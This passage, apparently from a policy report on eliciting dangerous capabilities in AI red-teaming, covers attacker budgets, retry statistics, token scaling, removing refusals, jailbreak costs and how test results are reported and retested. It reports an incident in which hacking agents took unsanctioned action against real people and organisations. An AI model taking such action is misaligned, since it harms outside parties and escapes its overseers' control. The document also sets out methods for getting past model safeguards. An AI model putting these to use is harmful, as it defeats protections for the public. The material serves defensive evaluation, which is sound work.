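| Computing budget | Lets the model work longer on each attempt | Anyone with money | About $85 for a long run in one of AISI's tests |
| Removing refusals | Gets past the safeguards, steals the weights or uses an open model | Depends on the model | Almost nothing for some open models; from $58 to more than $14,200 in FAR.AI's tests of closed ones |
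| Further training | Trains the model on the harmful task | A group with machine-learning engineers and a model it can train | Perhaps thousands of dollars, perhaps millions |
| Expert guidance | Has a specialist steer the model and correct it | A specialist, or a group that employs one | About £80 an hour at a senior government tester's pay |

Testers have no good reason to neglect prompting. Anyone can copy a good prompt, so even the weakest attacker can use the best one in circulation.

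### How often the attacker can try

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the attempts are independent, and the attacker can tell when one has worked. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is then:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, even though its success rate makes it look nearly useless.

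AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a long run against a practice company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a realistic price for an attempt.

| Chance of success per run | Chance of a success in 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Cost at $85 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 | About $255,000 |
| 2% | 18% | 149 | About $12,700 |
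| 30% | 97% | 9 | About $770 |
| 60% | Over 99.9% | 4 | $340 |

AISI often gives a model ten runs at a network. If the true success rate were 2%, there would be an 82% chance that all ten runs fail, so the testers would usually record the model as unable to do the task. A lone professional with RAND's OC2 budget of $10,000 could run the same model 117 times and would have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once.

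Retries also shrink the difference in success rates between weaker and stronger models. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed AISI's practice attack in three of ten attempts and a later version in six. That improvement raises the chance of success from 30% to 60% for an attacker with one attempt, but only from 83% to 99% for an attacker with five.

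The formula fails when attempts aren't independent. An average success rate of 2% across 100 networks could mean that a model has a 2% chance against each one, or that it always beats two and never beats the other 98. In the second case, retrying against any of the 98 wastes money. Testers can tell these cases apart only by testing the model repeatedly on the same network.

Defenders can also end the attempts. Suppose each failure carries a 20% chance that the blue team notices and locks the attacker out for good. The attacker's total chance of success, however many attempts they planned, is then:

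0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 9%

AI companies can link attempts in a similar way. OpenAI refuses a wider range of risky cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, so an attacker's early failures may make later attempts harder. However, an attacker who keeps notes on each failure may learn from them and do better than the formula predicts.

The attacker must also recognise a success. A hacker who gains control of a network knows it at once, but somebody with 100 sets of instructions for growing a pathogen, of which two would work, has to test them in a laboratory. At a week per test, finding the first good one could easily take most of a year. Retries therefore help much more in hacking than in biology, and a biology test that scores the best of many answers should also account for the time and effort needed to find it.

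### Letting the model work longer

In April 2026, AISI reported that models attacking its practice network, The Last Ones, were still making progress as their computing budgets approached 100 million tokens, the most it allowed. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The network has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

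Seven models that came out between August 2024 and February 2026 show how large the effect is. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved their results by up to 59%, and nobody needed extra skill to do it. Progress followed the logarithm of the budget:

steps completed ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens)

Under this pattern, each tenfold increase in spending buys about the same number of further steps, *b*. At Opus 4.6's prices, AISI's limit of 100 million tokens costs less than a tenth of an amateur's budget for a whole operation on RAND's scale. A criminal group with $1 million could afford four more tenfold increases. AISI stopped well before a determined amateur would run out of money, though its experiment doesn't show whether the pattern continues up to $1 million.

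The scores went out of date within weeks. The best run by any of the seven models completed 22 of the 32 steps, and Mythos Preview had completed all 32 by April. The lesson about budgets has held up better, including on AISI's newer network.

### Realistic tools and missing refusals

Real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may underestimate what they can do. But providing it has proved risky. *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

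AISI paused its riskiest tests. By October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and resumed most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An evaluator could instead copy useful public material into a closed environment. This would make the test somewhat less realistic, and the evaluator should report which tools an attacker would have had that the model did not.

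Removing refusals is simpler, at least for the company that owns the model. If a model refuses half the tasks, its score mixes what it can do with what it is willing to do. When CAISI compared American closed models with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, it disabled the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. This makes the comparison fairer, since anyone who has the weights can often remove a model's refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, refused a few hacking tasks, and AISI needed only a small number of repeat attempts to get past those refusals.

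AISI's network tests use no expert guidance, whereas Anthropic's biology exercise relied on it. Twenty hours of a specialist's time would cost about £1,600 at the rate in the table, many times the cost of the model's work. If a model can do the job alone, being able to pay for that specialist gives a gang much less of an advantage.

### OpenAI's attempt to train a dangerous model

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how capable further training could make the model in dangerous areas. Anyone would be able to retrain the released model, so testing only the original version would have left out attackers who did so. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model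 practises tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that scores well. The biology copy could browse the web, and the hacking copy practised on security puzzles.

Both copies still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk threshold. Gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models of the time, but it did not substantially advance what open models could do.

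The simulated attacker had OpenAI's own engineers and training methods, which almost no real attacker has. That makes the result more convincing, because weaker attackers would presumably have achieved less. But the exercise tested only one model, in 2025. In AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI did no special elicitation, so its figures probably underestimate the open models slightly. A company releasing weights today would have to repeat the training exercise and compare the result with current models, because o3 is no longer a very useful comparison.

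### What $168 bought

In December 2026, AISI published a test of OpenAI's newest models that made heavy use of some of these options and no use of others. The models had their cyber safeguards turned off and were given hacking tools and many hours to work, but no human help. The practice network, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as an enterprise network that AISI designed around a threat model.

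*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network AISI had spent five months building on all 12 of its runs, and that GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 of its runs that finished. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to last "a lot longer". Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, but even at that rate an attacker would rarely need to retry.

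The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while the typical GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If AISI had limited each run to 10 million tokens, it would have cut off the typical successful GPT-6.2 Astra run after about a seventh of its work. Even the fastest run, which took a little over five hours and cost about $50, would probably have hit that limit, and the same model would then have looked incapable.

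Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists how the network differed from a real one. Its machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The setup error also made the attack easier, because the models didn't first have to break into the machines that faced the outside.

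Other differences probably made the attack harder. The network had no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems found in large organisations, and bank testers often get in through these. AISI also thinks better agent software, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

The missing defenders matter most. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular tested the model on separate hacking tasks. It scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. On evasion it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. The newer model was therefore better at the skills Zero Energy rewards but hardly better at evasion, which an intruder needs against an alert blue team. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened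 targets.

### Cheap attackers and capable ones

The attacker in AISI's test belongs in RAND's lowest tier when judged by money, time and skill, since a hobbyist could spend $168 and leave a computer running overnight. The attacker's access is far more unusual, because the test used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that never refuses. To get the same access, a hobbyist would have to defeat the model's safeguards, steal its weights or misuse someone's special permission.

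That access could easily cost more than the hacking. FAR.AI estimated that a random search for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol would cost at least $14,200. If, for illustration, the same sum bought unrestricted use of GPT-6.2 Astra, one attack would cost about $14,400, but a hundred would cost about $31,000, or $310 each. The attacker pays for access only once, so the price deters a curious amateur much more than a gang with a list of victims. A thief with stolen weights would face different costs, since the $168 per attack is the price of using OpenAI's computers and the thief would need to find others.

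Access also gets easier with time. If open models stay four to seven months behind, the lag AISI measured for earlier ones, anyone could download a comparable model between about March and June 2027. AISI warns that its measurement doesn't predict whether open models will keep up with the latest jumps.

Testers can no longer assume that a cheap attacker is a weak one when the target is an unmonitored network. A red team that spends $168 on a model may now represent the technical skill of a professional group, and it would be a mistake to dismiss the result because the test was cheap. Amateurs and capable attackers now differ less in technical skill than in access, in staying hidden and in knowing what to do with a network after breaking into it.

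OpenAI's risk threshold reflects part of this change. A model can reach the "critical" level in hacking by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". AISI says its results support that rating for both Astra models. The definition suits an attacker with no expertise, since the model has to work alone. But it could miss a model that is dangerous only when a specialist steers it, so a company should test the model with a specialist even if it fails by itself.

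### What the EU code asks for

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets a written standard for elicitation from general-purpose AI models. Companies can follow it or meet the underlying law in another way. The law's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The terms below apply when a company carries out a full assessment of a model that could pose a "systemic risk", such as help with chemical or biological weapons or large cyber-attacks.

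| Subject | The code's terms | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | "At least a state-of-the-art level", with techniques that reduce the risk of underestimating the model or of being deceived by it | Which techniques count as state of the art |
| Matching | "Match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario", and match how customers are likely to use the model | How skilled or rich those misusers are |
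| Staff | Technical and subject expertise, indicated for example by a PhD, a widely used test method or three years of relevant work | The size of the team, beyond "adequate staffing" |
| Time | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests; "at least 20 business days" suits most risks and methods | How much longer a difficult test needs |
| Computing | "Adequate compute budgets", including for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs, parallel execution, and re-runs" | Any amount |
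| Access | The versions with the fewest safety measures and, where appropriate, the model's internal workings | When access to the internal workings is appropriate |

A company must also use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or an early search finds nobody suitable.

A company's elicitation has to match the attacker's and also reach the state of the art, so the company can't justify weak elicitation by choosing a weak attacker. The state of the art is the stricter standard when the attacker is a novice, because few novices could reach it. Matching the attacker is stricter, and perhaps impossible, when the attacker is a state with secret methods.

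The code defines the outside thieves it covers as roughly ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million, nearly the same as RAND's OC3. It gives no comparable figures for people who might misuse a model, so two companies could claim to match the same misuser while one spends $10 on each attempt and the other $10,000.

The suggested twenty business days is also ample for a company that already has a good test, but too short for a company that has to build one like Zero Energy from nothing. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in four days, from 10 to 13 November, but building the network beforehand had taken five months.

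Company reports already mention some of the right ways to increase elicitation effort. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these reports with the code and notes that some cyber tests used flexible token limits and some weapons-related tests reported results over five attempts. Five attempts are better than one, but a model that succeeds on 2% of attempts would have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

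### Whether to go beyond the attacker

A company tests a model before release, and attackers use it afterwards. Over the following months, attackers share better prompts, improve their software and get more for their money, so a test that exactly matched them when it was run may become too weak. AISI's cost figures suggest how fast prices can fall. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, which came out about four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5, which it roughly equalled five months later. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore buy between 2.5 and 45 times as much of the same work within half a year.

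But a company that puts unlimited effort into testing can make almost any model look dangerous. It could train a special version, give it twenty experts and a million dollars' worth of computing, and succeed at something no real attacker would manage. It might then withhold a useful model, or add filters that also block students and network defenders. It also couldn't spend that money on other tests. A single success at enormous expense doesn't show whether a gang could have done the same for $500, which is what the people designing the safeguards need to know.

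The company can resolve most of this disagreement by testing at several budgets and reporting the results at each one. Results at the lower budgets show what known attackers could do now, and those at the higher budgets indicate what may become affordable.

How far to extend the upper end of elicitation effort depends on whether the company can tighten safeguards later. If it controls access to the model, it can test again after a few months and tighten them then. Once the weights are public or stolen, it can still test the model, but it can no longer impose safeguards on the people who have a copy. The case for using much more effort than known attackers do is therefore much stronger for an open model, or for a closed one that a state has good reason to steal.

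### A rule for the budget

For each attacker in the threat model, the company should estimate the most that attacker would spend on using the model in one operation. It should then test up to ten times that amount:

highest test budget = 10 × the attacker's likely spending on the model

The factor of ten lies between the two price changes that AISI's figures imply, and it is one full step on the logarithmic curve. Two pairs of models are limited evidence, so the company should revise the factor as more data appear.

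Testers should start with a low budget and raise it tenfold each time, with every other setting matched to what the attacker could do. If the model succeeds reliably at a low budget, they can stop, because spending more would not change the decision. If it fails at every budget, they should look for spurious failures, fix them and run the test again. If performance is still rising at the highest budget, the test has not found the model's limit, and the company should plan as if the next step were within reach.

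Suppose the extortion gang in the earlier example would probably spend $1,000 per victim. The company would test at $100, $1,000 and $10,000, with the refusals removed, good agent software and an experienced hacker to guide some of the runs. Ten runs at each level would cost $111,000, plus the hacker's pay. Tests for the small group with a biologist should use more of the specialist's time and fewer retries, because the group couldn't check hundreds of answers.

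A company cannot afford to spend any multiple of a state's budget. To test what a state attacker could do, it should have its own engineers retrain the model, as OpenAI did in 2025, and spend as much on computing as it can justify. It should report the result as a lower bound on what a state could get from the stolen weights.

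## Stating what a result shows, and when to test again

A company warns readers about a result's limits when it reports the result as a lower bound, but not when it calls its model "robust to red-teaming". That phrase could describe a model that held out against ten specialists for six months or one that held out against two contractors for two weeks. The claim is also nearly impossible to disprove, because the company can always reply that a successful attacker was stronger than its red team.

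To justify a claim, the company should name the attacker, the scope, the staff, their hours, the help they received, the elicitation budget and the outcome. It could use this form of words:

> *Number* testers with *background* imitated *attacker*. They each spent *hours* over *weeks* attacking *model version, safeguards and systems*, but not *exclusions*. They received *help* and could spend *amount* on the model. They *outcome*. The result applies to attackers with no more than *this skill, time and access*.

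If the attack succeeded, the last sentence should read "at least" instead of "no more than", because stronger attackers could do the same.

Timm and colleagues' standard for AI safeguards is a good example of a limited claim. It requires companies to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art defences against a designated set of "readily accessible jailbreaks". A company that meets it can say it has dealt with those attacks, but not that its model would resist a patient expert.

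Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to a fixed list of 520 harmful prompts. Kaur would have the company report, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in 174 such prompts would get a harmful answer. This finding applies only to prompts like those on the list. But an expert who sends 520 messages, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run one campaign, which Kaur counts as one trial. At the same confidence level, one failed campaign rules out only success rates above 95%, and three rule out only rates above 63%. It takes 59 independent failed campaigns to rule out rates above 5%.

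### What reporting standards ask for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), and they warn that it isn't sufficient for red teaming. The table compares STREAM with Kaur's template for red-team results and the documents that the European Commission requires after a bank test.

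| Part of the claim | STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Kaur | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Type of attacker, route to harm and the abilities of concern | The harm and its threat model | The chosen scenarios |
| Scope | Model version and active safeguards | How far the prompts differ from real use | What the test included and left out, with reasons |
| Staff | Only people who grade answers or serve as a comparison | Nothing | The parties involved, and whether any testers were internal |
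| Hours | Effort spent on getting past safeguards | Number of independent trials | Length of the attack in days |
| Help | Whether the test used a model with weakened safeguards | Nothing | Every leg-up |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, further training and computing limits | How often the method works on a model known to be unsafe | Nothing |
| Outcome | Typical or best scores, with their uncertainty | Exact counts and an upper limit | Flags reached and missed, and what the blue team noticed |

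None of the three is enough on its own for an AI red team, though together they cover most of what a reader needs. The largest gap is in staffing, because none requires reporting the hours each tester worked.

McCaslin and colleagues also want companies to state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. Disclosing this makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad result. Companies can leave sensitive details out of the report if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. This largely answers the objection that a full report would help attackers. But the standard grades only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for thoroughly describing a poor test.

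In a preliminary review of nine public documents about advanced models, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. Even exact numbers can mislead. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, so the number of harmful answers could have been anywhere from four to 20 out of 1,640. The rate per answer is what matters for an ordinary customer, who asks once, while the rate per prompt is more relevant to an attacker, who can ask five times.

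### An illustration with one model and two attackers

In this invented example, a company tests one closed model against a fraud group with a small budget and a state team that has a year to work.

| Line of the plan | Fraud group | State team |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Three people of ordinary skill with $5,000, who try another model after 25 hours' work in total | A hundred specialists with $10 million and a year |
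| Evidence | Observed in the company's records of banned accounts | Skill observed in other attacks; interest in this model inferred |
| Goal | Material for a mass fraud | A copy of the weights |
| Flag | Usable answers to 40 of 50 fraud requests | A copy of a dummy file as large as the weights |
| In scope | Chat product, developer interface, sign-up checks and bans | Network, staff, offices and two suppliers that agreed |
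| Left out | Fine-tuning and stolen customer accounts | Bribes, threats and suppliers that refused |
| Staff | Three testers, including a fraud specialist | Six testers, including two machine-learning engineers, with a government adviser |
| Time | 12 weeks, or 480 hours each | 26 weeks, or 1,040 hours each |
| Help | A description of the safeguards after three weeks | None for eight weeks, then an employee's login, and later the access that a secret software flaw would give |
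| Elicitation budget | $50, $500 and $5,000 of model use | $200,000 of AI agents for the attack; a separate test of what a thief could do with the model |

Before the testers start, the company should write down what it will claim if they succeed and what it will claim if they fail, so that it can't soften the wording later.

If the testers in the fraud test don't reach the flag, the company could write: "Three testers, one a fraud specialist, spent 1,440 hours imitating a small fraud group and did not reach their goal. They could spend up to $5,000 on the model and learned how the safeguards worked after three weeks. If successes come at a steady rate, an equally skilled group that stops after 25 hours has at most a 5% chance of succeeding against this version." The company would also list the exclusions. It could not write that fraudsters will fail, because a 5% chance would still allow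 ten successes if 200 such groups tried.

A state test in which the attack fails supports a much weaker claim. The six testers spend 4,320 hours on the attack after receiving the login. If they never copy the file, the 5% limit covers an equally skilled intruder who does about 74 hours' work inside the network, which a hundred people could do in under an hour. The company can report that its internal defences held against six testers for 18 weeks and state how quickly the blue team noticed them, but it can't say that the weights are safe from a state.

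A success would support a stronger claim. If the testers copied the file in week 20, the company could write that six people with the stated help can steal the weights, so a state with the same foothold probably could too.

### A checklist for someone else's report

1. Who was the attacker, and what evidence supports the choice? Sinha and colleagues count threat models built on speculation among the common failings of AI red teams.
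2. What could a real attacker have tried that the testers could not? An easier route may bypass the model altogether.
3. Who were the testers, and how long did each of them work? *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that results are sensitive to the participants, the duration and the choice of tasks.
4. What were the testers told to look for? As Feffer and colleagues point out, an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that its instructions left out.
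5. What help did they receive, and when?
6. Has the same team beaten a similar system that is known to be weak?
7. What could the same people have done without the model? *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that red-team reports rarely include this comparison, so readers can't tell how much the model adds to an ordinary web search.
8. Which model version and safeguards did the team attack, and do customers still use them?
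9. Who paid for the test, and who could remove findings from the report?

A company may have run a good test even if it has answered few of these questions in public. Readers can still take the successful attacks it reports seriously, but should give little weight to the failed ones. They should be wary of ranking companies by attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats such a rate as an estimate of something that only a threat model can define, so two rates based on different attackers don't measure the same thing.

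### What happens after the attack

The European Commission sets deadlines for the steps a bank must take after the attack ends, and most of them have an equivalent at an AI company.

| Deadline | Bank | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| End of the attack | The control team lead tells the blue team | The test's leaders tell the network defenders and the staff who review accounts |
| Within 4 weeks | The testers report what worked, what failed and which leg-ups they used | The testers do the same, and add the model version, hours and spending |
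| Within 10 weeks of the attack | The blue team matches its own records to each step of the attack | Staff match filter warnings, account reviews and network alarms to each step |
| Within the same 10 weeks | Both sides replay the attack and hold a purple-team exercise | Engineers adjust the defences while the testers try variations |
| Within 8 weeks of the authority's notice that both reports are complete | The bank submits a summary and a remediation plan | The company writes a repair plan |
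| After the authority approves the summary and plan | The authority issues an attestation | An outside body confirms how the company ran the test |

This takes up to 18 weeks, plus the time the authority needs to check the reports. An AI company can't wait that long to fix a universal jailbreak that anyone could find. Banks don't have to wait either, because the ECB lets a control team start repairing a critical weakness during the attack, with as little disturbance to the test as possible. For other faults, an AI company could use Gekker and colleagues' example deadlines of two and four weeks. They also want rules for weaknesses that the testers noticed but couldn't exploit, and for deciding when a fault calls for a redesign instead of a patch.

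A bank's remediation plan must state the underlying cause of each fault, the proposed repair, its priority and expected completion, who is responsible, and the risk of leaving the fault alone. The cause is especially important for AI safeguards, because if engineers teach a filter to block the exact requests in the testers' report, the repair will look successful in a retest with those requests, but slightly different ones may still get through.

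### Who checks the repairs

For the largest banks, a supervisory team at the ECB assesses the results and the remediation plan. The Commission doesn't require the plan to include another attack on the repaired system, so a bank could comply without bringing the testers back. Given how often the same weaknesses recur across British banks, it seems a mistake for AI companies to leave out the retest too.

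After an AI company repairs a fault, it should have the original testers repeat their attack to see whether the fault is fixed. A second team should then spend about as long looking for a way around the repair as the first team spent finding the fault. Someone outside the company should read both results before the company declares the repair complete. A government institute could do this for safeguards, and embedded assessors could do it for internal systems if they had enough access.

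But a company can end an arrangement with assessors it invited. Gekker and colleagues point to a stronger arrangement in the American nuclear industry, where the regulator stations at least two inspectors full-time at each operating reactor. A resident inspector at an AI company could check a repair within days, and the company couldn't send the inspector away.

The attestation shows little about a bank's security. It gives the test's dates and length, the functions in scope, any that went untested, and whether the bank used internal testers. It doesn't have to name the simulated attackers or state whether they reached their flags. That is enough for a bank, because its supervisors have the full reports, but an AI company also needs to inform customers and the public. Its attestation should include the claim that the test justifies, specifying the attacker simulated and the help the testers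 received. Otherwise the company could advertise the attestation as proof that it had passed the test.

### When the old result expires

The ECB says banks are tested every three years because of the tests' cost and the resources they need, and it can change the interval. A company that released a model every five months, the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, would release about seven in three years, and it might change its filters within weeks. An AI company should therefore test again whenever a change could make its last claim false.

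| What changed | What to test again | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Its capabilities and safeguards | The threat model and most network results |
| New tools or access | The new route, and tasks that the tools could make easier | Results for routes that the change doesn't affect |
| A safeguard | Every attack that worked before, then a search for new ones | Capability results obtained with refusals removed |
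| Intelligence about attackers | Whatever the newly described attacker can do that the testers could not | All results, if that attacker is no stronger than the simulated one |
| A real break-in or serious misuse | The route the attacker used, and similar ones | Results for unrelated routes |
| None of these for a year | The company's network and staff | The threat model, after a review |

The yearly test is meant to catch changes in passwords, settings and staff, which can happen even when the model stays the same. A full test would be wasteful for a minor update, so the company could first run a stored set of attacks and order a longer test if any of them worked.

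Such a quick check can find common faults but not rare ones. By Kaur's calculation, 299 independent attempts leave less than a 5% chance of missing a fault that appears once in 100 attempts. For a fault that appears once in 10,000, the company would need 29,956. Variations on one prompt also tend to succeed or fail together, so they are worth fewer independent attempts:

effective attempts = attempts ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

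Here *m* is the number of variations on each prompt, and *ρ* measures how closely their results agree, from 0 to 1. With 25 variations and a *ρ* of 0.1, 300 attempts give only about as much information as 88 independent ones.

In capability tests, a success remains useful evidence for longer than a failure does. If a model has broken into a practice network, the company can usually assume that a more capable successor could too, and spend its money on a harder test. A failure is weak evidence about what the next model can do, as AISI found when GPT-6 Astra broke into a network that GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed to break into.

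Stored attacks against safeguards lose value once engineers have trained a model or filter to stop them. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some test material under controlled access. A company could also withhold some of its successful attacks from the engineers who build its filters and use those attacks to check whether the repairs work more generally, as long as it fixes the underlying faults.

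The published claim should be dated and list the changes that would invalidate it. A customer reading it four months later could then check whether it still applies to the model on sale.
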